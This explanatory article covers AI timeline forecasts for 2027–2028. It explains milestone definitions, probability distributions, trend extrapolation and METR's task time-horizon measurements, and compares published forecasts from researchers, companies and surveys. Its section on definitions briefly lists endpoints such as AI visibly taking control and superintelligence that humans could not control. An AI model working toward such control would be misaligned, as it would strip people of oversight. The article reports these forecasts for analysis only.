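# Forecasts of advanced AI for 2027 and 2028, and how they are derived from trends

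## What exactly is being forecast, and what does a forecast date mean?

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a milestone, meaning a defined level of ability. Company heads, survey panels, professional forecasters and small research groups all publish them. As of December 2026, many forecasters expect AI that could take over AI research, or match top experts at most kinds of work, around 2027 or 2028. Others put similar-sounding milestones near the middle of the century. Many of the forecasts for 2027 or 2028 are based on a measured trend. The forecaster plots how fast AI has been improving, decides what level of ability the milestone requires, and extends the line to that level.

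Part of the disagreement is about what "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) means. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and helped coin the term, said in Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025) that when he asks people why they expect AGI in three years, or in twenty, they often turn out to mean different things by it. In some cases, he agrees with what they think will happen.

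### The milestones, from narrow to broad

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group founded by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses milestones that track the automation of AI research. The narrowest is the Automated Coder (AC). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes it as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's older forecasts use a similar but somewhat stronger milestone, the "superhuman coder".

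A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can do all of AI research, including choosing which experiments are worth running, a skill known as research taste. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets the bar roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on its automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is more capable still. *Do we already have AGI?* (Todd) summarises the project's definition of ASI as a system whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

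The definitions of AC and SAR both rest on a hypothetical choice. A company is unlikely to have to choose between its engineers and its AI, so people will have to judge whether AC has arrived by estimating how much the work would slow down without one or the other. The definitions are fairly precise, but an outsider would struggle to check whether a system meets them.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the older and looser term. METR's *AGI*, an overview from a group that tests AI models, cites a 1997 definition that covered systems usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI*, a paper by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and many others, requires the versatility and proficiency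 of a well-educated adult, which it divides into ten abilities taken from a psychological theory of human cognition. Todd reports that GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57% on that scale.

Legg prefers to define AGI in levels. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive things people can typically do. "Full AGI" can do everything human minds have managed, including developing new physical theories and composing great symphonies. Legg would test for minimal AGI in two stages. The AI first takes a large battery of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and falling below that level on any one task disqualifies it. If it passes, a team gets a month or more, with full access to the system's internals, to look for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI cannot.

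The definition of AGI varies even within one company. The DeepMind Institute, an essay platform that Legg co-directs, defined AGI in September 2026 as a system showing all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). This definition is closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis, Legg's co-founder, has proposed an "Einstein Test" for such a system. Judging by its name, few typical people would pass it.

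The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters, uses a strict definition of AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI must be commercially available, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the same article gives a different wording, with top human performance as the standard and no price cap, so anyone quoting the panel's dates should say which version they mean.

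| Milestone | Range of tasks | Human standard | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Coding at an AI company | The company's own engineers | None |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI research | A team of the world's best researchers, without AI | None |
| AGI (LEAP) | Every mainly non-physical job | 90th-percentile professional | On sale, with a cap on cost |
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Cognitive tasks typical of people | A typical person | No gap that testers can find |
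| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top experts | None |

The table is ordered roughly from narrow to broad, which may not be the order of arrival. Breadth is separate from level of skill. An AI could outdo the best research team and still fail a visual puzzle that any adult can solve, in which case SAR would come before minimal AGI. LEAP's AGI requires less skill than TED-AI but could arrive later, because it must also be for sale and cheap enough to run.

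### A date is a summary of many possible dates

A forecaster who says "2029" usually has a probability distribution in mind, which assigns a chance to each possible year. Here is an invented example that a forecaster might have written at the start of 2026.

| Period | Chance that the milestone arrives in it | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
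| 2028 | 16% | 44% |
| 2029 | 12% | 56% |
| 2030 | 9% | 65% |
| 2031–2040 | 25% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2027 (the 25% for the 2030s is spread over ten years). The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, falls around the middle of 2029. The same person can therefore call 2027 the most likely year and still give a 72% chance that the milestone won't have been reached by the end of that year. The mode and the median differ because the distribution is lopsided, since the milestone can't arrive before today but could take decades. The forecast has no average date because it includes some chance that the milestone is never reached.

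Many published dates are also conditional forecasts, which hold only if some stated thing happens. The AI Futures Project's dates since August 2026 assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* the group admitted that it had been unclear about this before, and that some of its members had been assuming the opposite of what its own documentation implied. LEAP asks its question in two steps. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a median date of 2050. Half of 80% is 40%, so the chance of AGI by 2050, counting the futures where it never comes, is nearer 40% than 50%. (Multiplying medians across a panel is only roughly right.)

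### The AI 2027 scenario and how newspapers misread it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known case of a mode being mistaken for a median. It narrates the next few years month by month through a fictional company, OpenBrain, and has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows down. The scenario draws on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander, a blogger who did much of the writing, summarised the plot in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In 2027 coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes the human level around the middle of that year and becomes superintelligent by early 2028.

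The team was not confident of 2027. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, but the team kept the scenario in 2027 because he still considered it the most likely single year and because, Alexander conceded, changing it would have been annoying. The forecaster Eli Lifland, another co-author, had a median of 2031. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" future, faster than most of what the team expected but not one they could rule out.

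In December 2025, the group released a new forecasting model, which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and others reported that the expert behind AI 2027 had postponed the end of humanity. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* described mistakes in the coverage. Some articles implied that the team had been sure of 2027. Several compared the mode of the old forecast with the new model's output when every setting was at its median, which is a different statistic. Several also mistook the date on the model's website for Kokotajlo's view, but the default settings were Lifland's.

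Comparing medians with medians gives a smaller but still real shift. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI, in the sense of TED-AI, moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. Starting from the 2027 in the title would overstate Kokotajlo's shift by about a year. The group accepted some of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians very prominently. The dates have since moved earlier. In November 2026, the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gave 2027 as each author's expected date for SAR, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

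A forecaster's own date can also differ from their model's. In January 2026, Lifland's personal median for AC was about a year and a half later than the model's. For TED-AI it was a year and a half earlier, because Lifland thought the model left out factors that would speed up the final stage before TED-AI.

### How a trend becomes a date

Many measures of AI grow by doubling. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found performance in some areas doubling every eight months. Take an invented measure that stands at 1 in December 2026 and has that doubling time, and suppose that the milestone corresponds to 32. Going from 1 to 32 takes five doublings (2, 4, 8, 16, 32), so the wait is 40 months and the date is April 2030. In general:

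waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target level ÷ present level)

This is extrapolation, which assumes that a trend will continue at the same rate as in the past. Forecasters usually draw such trends on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances up the axis represent multiplying by the same factor. The step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 16 to 32, so steady doubling makes a straight line, which is easy to extend.

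An error in the doubling time can move the date more than an error in the target. If the true target is 64 instead of 32, the date moves eight months later, to December 2030. If the doubling time is five months instead of eight, the wait falls from 40 months to 25, and the date becomes January 2029. Growth can also be superexponential, with each doubling quicker than the one before. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the original 40 months become about 33.

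### What moves the trend

AI models improve through more computation (the amount of arithmetic used in training), better algorithms and better data. *AI 2027* gives figures of about 3 × 10²³ operations for training GPT-3 and about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, nearly 70 times as many. The world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, according to an analysis by the research group Epoch AI in the reading list of 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. Better algorithms reach the same ability with less computation. Forecasters often combine computation and algorithms into one measure, effective compute, which counts efficiency gains as extra computation. Legg thinks the right training data is enough to fix some weaknesses, such as reasoning about what is in a picture, but that learning new skills on the job would probably need new algorithms as well.

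A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers, so that extra computation during use improves the result. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were the first. Their effect on forecasts shows how much one new method can move them. Short timelines spread quickly through the field in early 2025, as Wiblin (2026) recounts, but by the end of that year people's forecast dates were later than they had been before reasoning models existed.

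Until recently, only humans looked for better algorithms. If AI does part of that work, algorithms improve faster, which produces better AI that does more of the work. A trend measured when only humans did the work would then underestimate later progress. Forecasters call the extreme version of this feedback loop, in which progress becomes very rapid, an intelligence explosion. However, making researchers more productive doesn't speed up progress by the same factor, because experiments also need chips and time. Lifland and colleagues therefore distinguish uplift, which is how many times more productive people are with AI, from the overall pace of progress. They write that a 1.7-fold rise in the overall pace is a much bigger deal than a 1.7-fold rise in productivity.

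### Inside the company, on sale, in the economy

Forecasts often leave unclear whether a date refers to when a capability is developed, released, or widely used. A company can have a capability for months before any customer can use it, and can sell it for years before it changes how most people work.

AC and SAR concern what an AI company would do with the AI it already has, so their dates mark when something happens inside the company, and outsiders might learn of it late. These dates still matter because an AI that speeds up research does so whether or not anyone else can buy it. LEAP's date comes after release, because the system has to be commercially available and more than half of the panel has to be convinced that it exists, which adds time.

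For Legg, AGI marks the moment in history when machines can do the cognitive things that people typically do. It need not revolutionise the world, since the typical person isn't an Einstein. Other people define AGI by its effects on society, such as the economic growth it causes. Someone who waits for those effects could agree with Legg about every technical step and still name a later year. In the *AI 2027* story, the economic effects follow soon after the technical advances, with superintelligence by early 2028 and most of the economy automated by about 2029. Alexander and others on the team expected the automation to go more slowly.

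## What do the published forecasts for 2027 and 2028 say?

In November 2026 several prominent forecasters published new dates or odds for AI that can take over AI research or outdo experts in nearly every field. Most think it will probably arrive between 2027 and 2030. The large surveys of experts are older and mostly put comparable milestones between 2047 and 2050, though the answers to one survey question gave a date in the next century.

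### Individuals and small groups

A METR report prompted the November round of forecasts. It estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI itself. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project responded within days. They all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. They published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but they doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

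The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) moved in the same direction but not as far. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he put the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows AI development, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. He also worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

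Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a safety research organisation, and used to run AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, by November 2027, if developers don't slow down. He meant systems much better than humans at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. One in three is below 50%, so his median date is later than November 2027.

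Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed him, had announced his own change of mind three days earlier. He would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months, and AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

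Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already changed his forecast in October. He expects AGI, meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, which Kanchwala puts at roughly 2028 or 2029.

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, also came out in October. The last of its nine predictions for the next 12 months reads, in full, "AGI 2027", and the report does not define AGI. In a Korean article, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), Jason Lee (2026) points out that the other eight predictions describe events that could be checked. One of them, which is close to SAR, is that an autonomous AI team will set its own agenda and beat human-led research on AI models, given equal time and computing power. At the end of 2027, that prediction will be more informative than the one about AGI. Lee allows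 that leaving AGI undefined might be the honest choice, since picking a definition largely fixes the date.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the idea that larger models will lead to AGI, predicted in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. He also doubted that many people would still publicly disagree, but by November 2026 quite a few did so.

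### What the companies have announced

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company had an "internal goal" of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal." A target differs from a forecast because a company may choose a date to motivate its staff or attract investors, and it can set a goal that it has less than an even chance of meeting.

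Anthropic has been vaguer about when AI could design and build its own successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) dates that step "20XX?" in an illustrated timeline. The company writes that the step is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. It is more specific about task length, writing that if the trend holds, AI could by 2027 complete tasks that take a person weeks. It considers a stall in the trend unlikely.

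At Davos in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would outperform nearly everyone at nearly everything in two to three years, according to Kanchwala. That means between January 2027 and January 2028.

### Surveys and Metaculus

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) ran its eighth survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Its experts include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. The panel also includes superforecasters, so called because they predicted accurately in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and a large group from the general public.

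The experts' median year of 2050 for AGI comes from this survey. It assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the experts gave an 80% chance. On the same assumption, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, reports a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, the chances fall to roughly 20% and 60%. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree, and their median year for AGI was 2047.

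In its autumn 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts received answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. It asked them when machines, without human help, would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continues without major disruption. The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. It also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, and the combined forecast for that reached 50% in 2116.

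Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from its users, who don't stake money on their answers. In early 2026, its combined forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031, according to the Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site. Those figures are second-hand and predate the November round, so they are weak evidence of what Metaculus users think now.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or chance | Condition | Issued | Basis |
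|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, AI Futures Project | SAR: a company would rather rely on it than on the best human team | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Nov 2026 | Models and judgement |
| Lifland and colleagues, AI Futures Project | TED-AI: better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Nov 2026 | Models and judgement |
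| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat below 50% in 2027 | No deliberate slowdown | Nov 2026 | Personal judgement |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence: much better than humans at almost everything | About 1 in 3 within a year | Developers don't slow down | Nov 2026 | Personal judgement |
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years | None stated | Nov 2026 | Personal judgement |
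| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | None stated | Nov 2026 | Personal judgement |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | None stated | Nov 2026 | Forecasting group |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion giving AI better than any human expert | Above 50% before 2029 | No substantial slowdown | Nov 2026 | Personal judgement |
| Ege Erdil | Intelligence explosion giving AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | None stated | Nov 2026 | Personal judgement |
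| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | None stated | Nov 2026 | Personal judgement |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI: full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years | None stated | Oct 2026 | Personal judgement |
| State of AI Report | AGI, undefined | 2027 | None stated | Oct 2026 | Authors' judgement |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | None stated | Oct 2025 | Company target |
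| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | Two to three years | None stated | Jan 2025 | Personal judgement |
| Marcus | AGI | Not in 2026 or 2027 | None stated | Around the start of 2026 | Personal judgement |
| Metaculus | AGI | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2031 | None stated | Early 2026 | Combined user forecasts |
| LEAP experts | AGI: beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at limited cost | Median 2050 | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists (80% likely) | June 2026 | Survey |
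| LEAP superforecasters | The same AGI | Median 2047 | The same (80% likely) | June 2026 | Survey |
| AI Impacts respondents | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 | No major disruption to science | Autumn 2023 | Survey |
| AI Impacts respondents | Every occupation fully automatable | 50% by 2116 | No major disruption to science | Autumn 2023 | Survey |

### How much comes from definitions

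The last two rows show how much a question's wording can affect the forecast. The AI Impacts respondents put the two milestones 69 years apart, with the one for tasks in this century and the one for occupations in the next, even though a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, since jobs consist of tasks.

LEAP's date is late partly because of the price cap and the need for the panel's agreement, and partly because one profession that is hard to automate would be enough to delay AGI. SAR has none of these requirements.

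"Superintelligence" also has no settled meaning. Patel uses it for AI at least as good as the best experts in every field, which is close to TED-AI. Christiano uses it for AI that people couldn't compete with. Mowshowitz applies it even to a system that can only automate AI research. He also lists six different endpoints that people use when they talk about timelines, including the development of a particular capability, AI visibly taking control, and the death of everyone on Earth. Another is the point when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, which could come before AI visibly takes control.

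For people who expect an intelligence explosion, though, the choice of milestone makes little difference. Mowshowitz expects SAR to lead quickly to TED-AI, because a company would use it to build better AI. The AI Futures Project's figures also put the two milestones close together. Someone who doesn't expect an explosion could put years or decades between automating AI research and automating, say, law or accounting. So definitions explain a large part of the spread only for people who expect fairly steady progress. This makes it impossible to divide the 20-odd years between the earliest and latest AGI dates neatly into a share for definitions and a share for real disagreement.

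### How much comes from the date of issue

The same forecaster can give different dates at different times. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the length of task AI could handle was doubling faster than he had thought. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, moved the group's dates only slightly earlier. At that point, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of SAR before 2029.

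The forecasts shifted much more in November. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's estimates that AI had already sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the group's fastest model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. The 50% point for SAR moved from the end of 2028 to some time in 2027. Sentinel moved by about three years.

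Hassabis's forecast changed less than the wording suggests. Earlier in 2026 he had said three to five years, though Kanchwala notes that outlets disagree about his earlier figures. If he said it in January, he meant January 2029 to January 2031. Two to three years from October 2026 means October 2028 to October 2029. The near end of the window moved only three months earlier and the far end 15 months earlier, and the rest of the change in wording reflects the time that passed between the two forecasts.

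Mowshowitz doubts that the METR report should have changed people's forecasts so much. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the speed of their internal work for months, and he thinks many people who updated in November were correcting for not having taken these accounts seriously earlier. If he is right, the difference between a May forecast and a November one partly reflects how much attention the forecaster had given those accounts, as well as the information available at the time.

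LEAP's experts answered in April and May, before any of this. If their median had since moved as far as Sentinel's, it would now be around 2047, still two decades after the AI Futures Project's date for SAR, so timing alone seems to explain only a small part of that gap. However, how far the experts would have moved is a guess. The panel's opinion moved slowly between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. In both surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

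The panel's older answers may also be different if given today. In 2025, its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). AI had solved one of these famous mathematics problems by the autumn of 2026.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil on the same event

On 27 November Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Discussing the same event on the same day removes most of the differences in definition and timing between their forecasts. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarised Kokotajlo's estimate as above 50% and Erdil's as around 20%. In the conversation Erdil said 10–20% over the next three years,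 a longer period than the summary covers, so 20% is probably the top of his range.

The forecasters disagree mainly about whether software improvements alone can drive an explosion in AI progress while an AI company's stock of chips stays fixed and its supply of real-world data stays roughly fixed. Erdil accepts that the feedback loop could produce a lot of progress before it fizzles out, perhaps ten years' worth in six months, but thinks the evidence is too weak to expect this.

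Kokotajlo bases his figure on when AI research will be fully automated and what would follow. He thinks full automation is slightly more likely than not in 2027, though 2028 or 2029 is possible. Once it happens, he thinks progress will more likely than not accelerate a lot. If it does, he expects AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly quickly.

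Two people can agree about how soon AI will take over research and still disagree about whether to expect an explosion before 2029. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both give an 80% chance that AI research is automated early enough for an explosion to finish by then. If one gives a 70% chance that an explosion then follows and the other gives 25%, their overall figures are 56% and 20%. News of further progress in automation would barely narrow this gap. It would narrow much more with evidence about whether automation speeds up the next round of progress.

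According to Patel, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. The 13-year gap overstates their difference, because "full automation" may well include physical work and Erdil's distribution is lopsided. If he expected both events at about the same time, he would be putting 20% on roughly the next two years, or about 10 percentage points a year, and only another 30% on the 11 or so years after that, or fewer than three points a year. On this reading, Erdil thinks that an explosion would probably come soon if it comes at all, and that otherwise the wait could be long.

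Erdil's 20% is odds of one to four, so he would reach 50%, or even odds, after seeing evidence four times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that isn't. A few good measurements could supply evidence that strong. The two men agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different, and that either figure is high enough for society to need a plan.

Erdil's forecast also differs greatly from the surveys. He gives his milestone about the same chance of being reached in the next two years as LEAP's median expert gives AGI by 2039, although the two milestones differ. For 2027 he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed.

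Survey respondents also disagree substantially with one another. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts, across all questions, to differences between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. Even if all the experts agreed, a wide range of dates would remain.

### Interests and selection effects

Company leaders have a reason to name early dates, because the prospect of AGI helps them attract money and staff. A reader's comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The case for AGI by 2030* compares trusting them on timelines with trusting tobacco executives on the safety of tobacco. But company leaders also see unreleased models and internal data, and naming early dates may invite regulation. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that company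 leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Investors have a similar interest in early dates. Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, mentions his stakes in several AI companies, but also writes that no one has yet demonstrated fully autonomous, sustained self-improvement.

Safety researchers often want governments and companies to act quickly, and an early date makes their case more urgent. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, in the same post as their forecast. People who already think powerful AI is near are also more likely to take up this work. But the AI Futures Project published later dates in 2025 even though they weakened its case. Christiano belongs to more than one group because he also sits on OpenAI's board, but he gave his forecast as a private citizen.

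Sceptics also have reputations to protect. Marcus prefers hybrids of neural networks and older, rule-based methods, so slow progress from enlarging today's models would support his research programme. He also grades his own predictions, and counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence ones for 2025 as correct.

The survey results depend on who is asked and who answers, though not on one person's interests. AI Impacts got replies from 21% of the researchers it approached in 2016 and 17% in 2022, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. Researchers with strong views may be more likely to reply, and being good at AI research doesn't make someone good at forecasting. Superforecasters have proved their skill, but mostly on geopolitical questions, where predicting little change is often right. Of the groups that Todd scored, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the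 most.

The November forecasts also have a selection problem. Forecasters who read the METR report and kept their dates may be less likely to publish than those who moved a date by three years, so the forecasts that attracted attention that month may overstate how far opinion as a whole had moved. A forecaster's employer is an imperfect guide to their views too. Erdil works for the company whose AI research Hassabis leads, but his median for full automation is more than a decade later than Hassabis's date for AGI.

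## How does the length of tasks AI can complete become a forecast date?

In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his date for the Automated Coder partly because of a trend in METR's data. METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, which it calls a time horizon. A model has a 50% time horizon of two hours if METR predicts that it would succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The two hours describe the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works. When AI agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

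### Timing people and testing agents

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a software developer between one and 30 seconds. Another 97 were longer problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take from one minute to about 30 hours. The last seven were machine learning research problems of about eight hours each.

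| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out which of four files is a shell script |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Work out from examples how to convert data between two formats, and write the script |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster |

METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and asked them to finish each task as quickly as possible. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The 2025 paper used more than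 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

AI agents then attempt the same tasks. An agent here is a model plus software that gives it tools and lets it work through many steps. METR now runs each agent six times on every task, and a program scores each attempt.

### From success rates to a horizon

Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as:

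ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human takes and p is the model's chance of success, so p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds of success. β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and α sets how far along the scale the curve sits. At a 50% chance the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0. At 80% the odds are 4, and their logarithm is about 1.39. Solving for t gives the two horizons:

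50% horizon = 2^(α ÷ β)

80% horizon = 2^((α − 1.39) ÷ β)

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. That implies a β of about 0.6, so each doubling of task length cuts the model's odds of success by almost half. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour would have an 80% chance of completing a 12-minute task and about a 23% chance of completing a four-hour one.

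The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people predicts a model's average success better than its success on any particular task.

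The last step is to plot each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line to the logarithms:

log₂(horizon) = a + b × release date

The slope b is the number of doublings per year, and 12 ÷ b is the doubling time in months. A slope of 1.7 gives about seven months. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the method estimates the horizons without using release dates, so it doesn't force the points onto a straight line. METR also fitted other curves to the data for models released up to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity as it approaches a fixed date.

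### What METR has measured since March 2025

In March 2025, the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. They extended the trend and forecast a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated time horizon of 320 minutes. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, or about 4.3 months, compared with 165 days on the old suite. Part of the drop in doubling time came from the choice of tasks. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of the earlier GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for the later GPT-5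 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

The choice of starting year had an even larger effect. METR had not retested the oldest models, so for the full period since 2019 it combined old and new estimates, and the doubling time was still about seven months. Since 2024 it was only 89 days, or 2.9 months. A forecaster could therefore quote 7, 4.3 or 2.9 months from the same publication. (News reports in November 2026 said that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, but that figure is close to the later version's trend since 2023.)

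In the spring, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its results page in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

METR replaced the suite on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite has more open-ended and much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best published figures for the new horizons are second-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons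 are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

| Measurement | Task suite | A leading model's 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 50 minutes | About 7 months since 2019 |
| January 2026 | 228 tasks | Claude Opus 4.5, about 5 hours 20 minutes | 4.3 months since 2023 |
| Spring 2026 | 228 tasks | Claude Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours | No new estimate |
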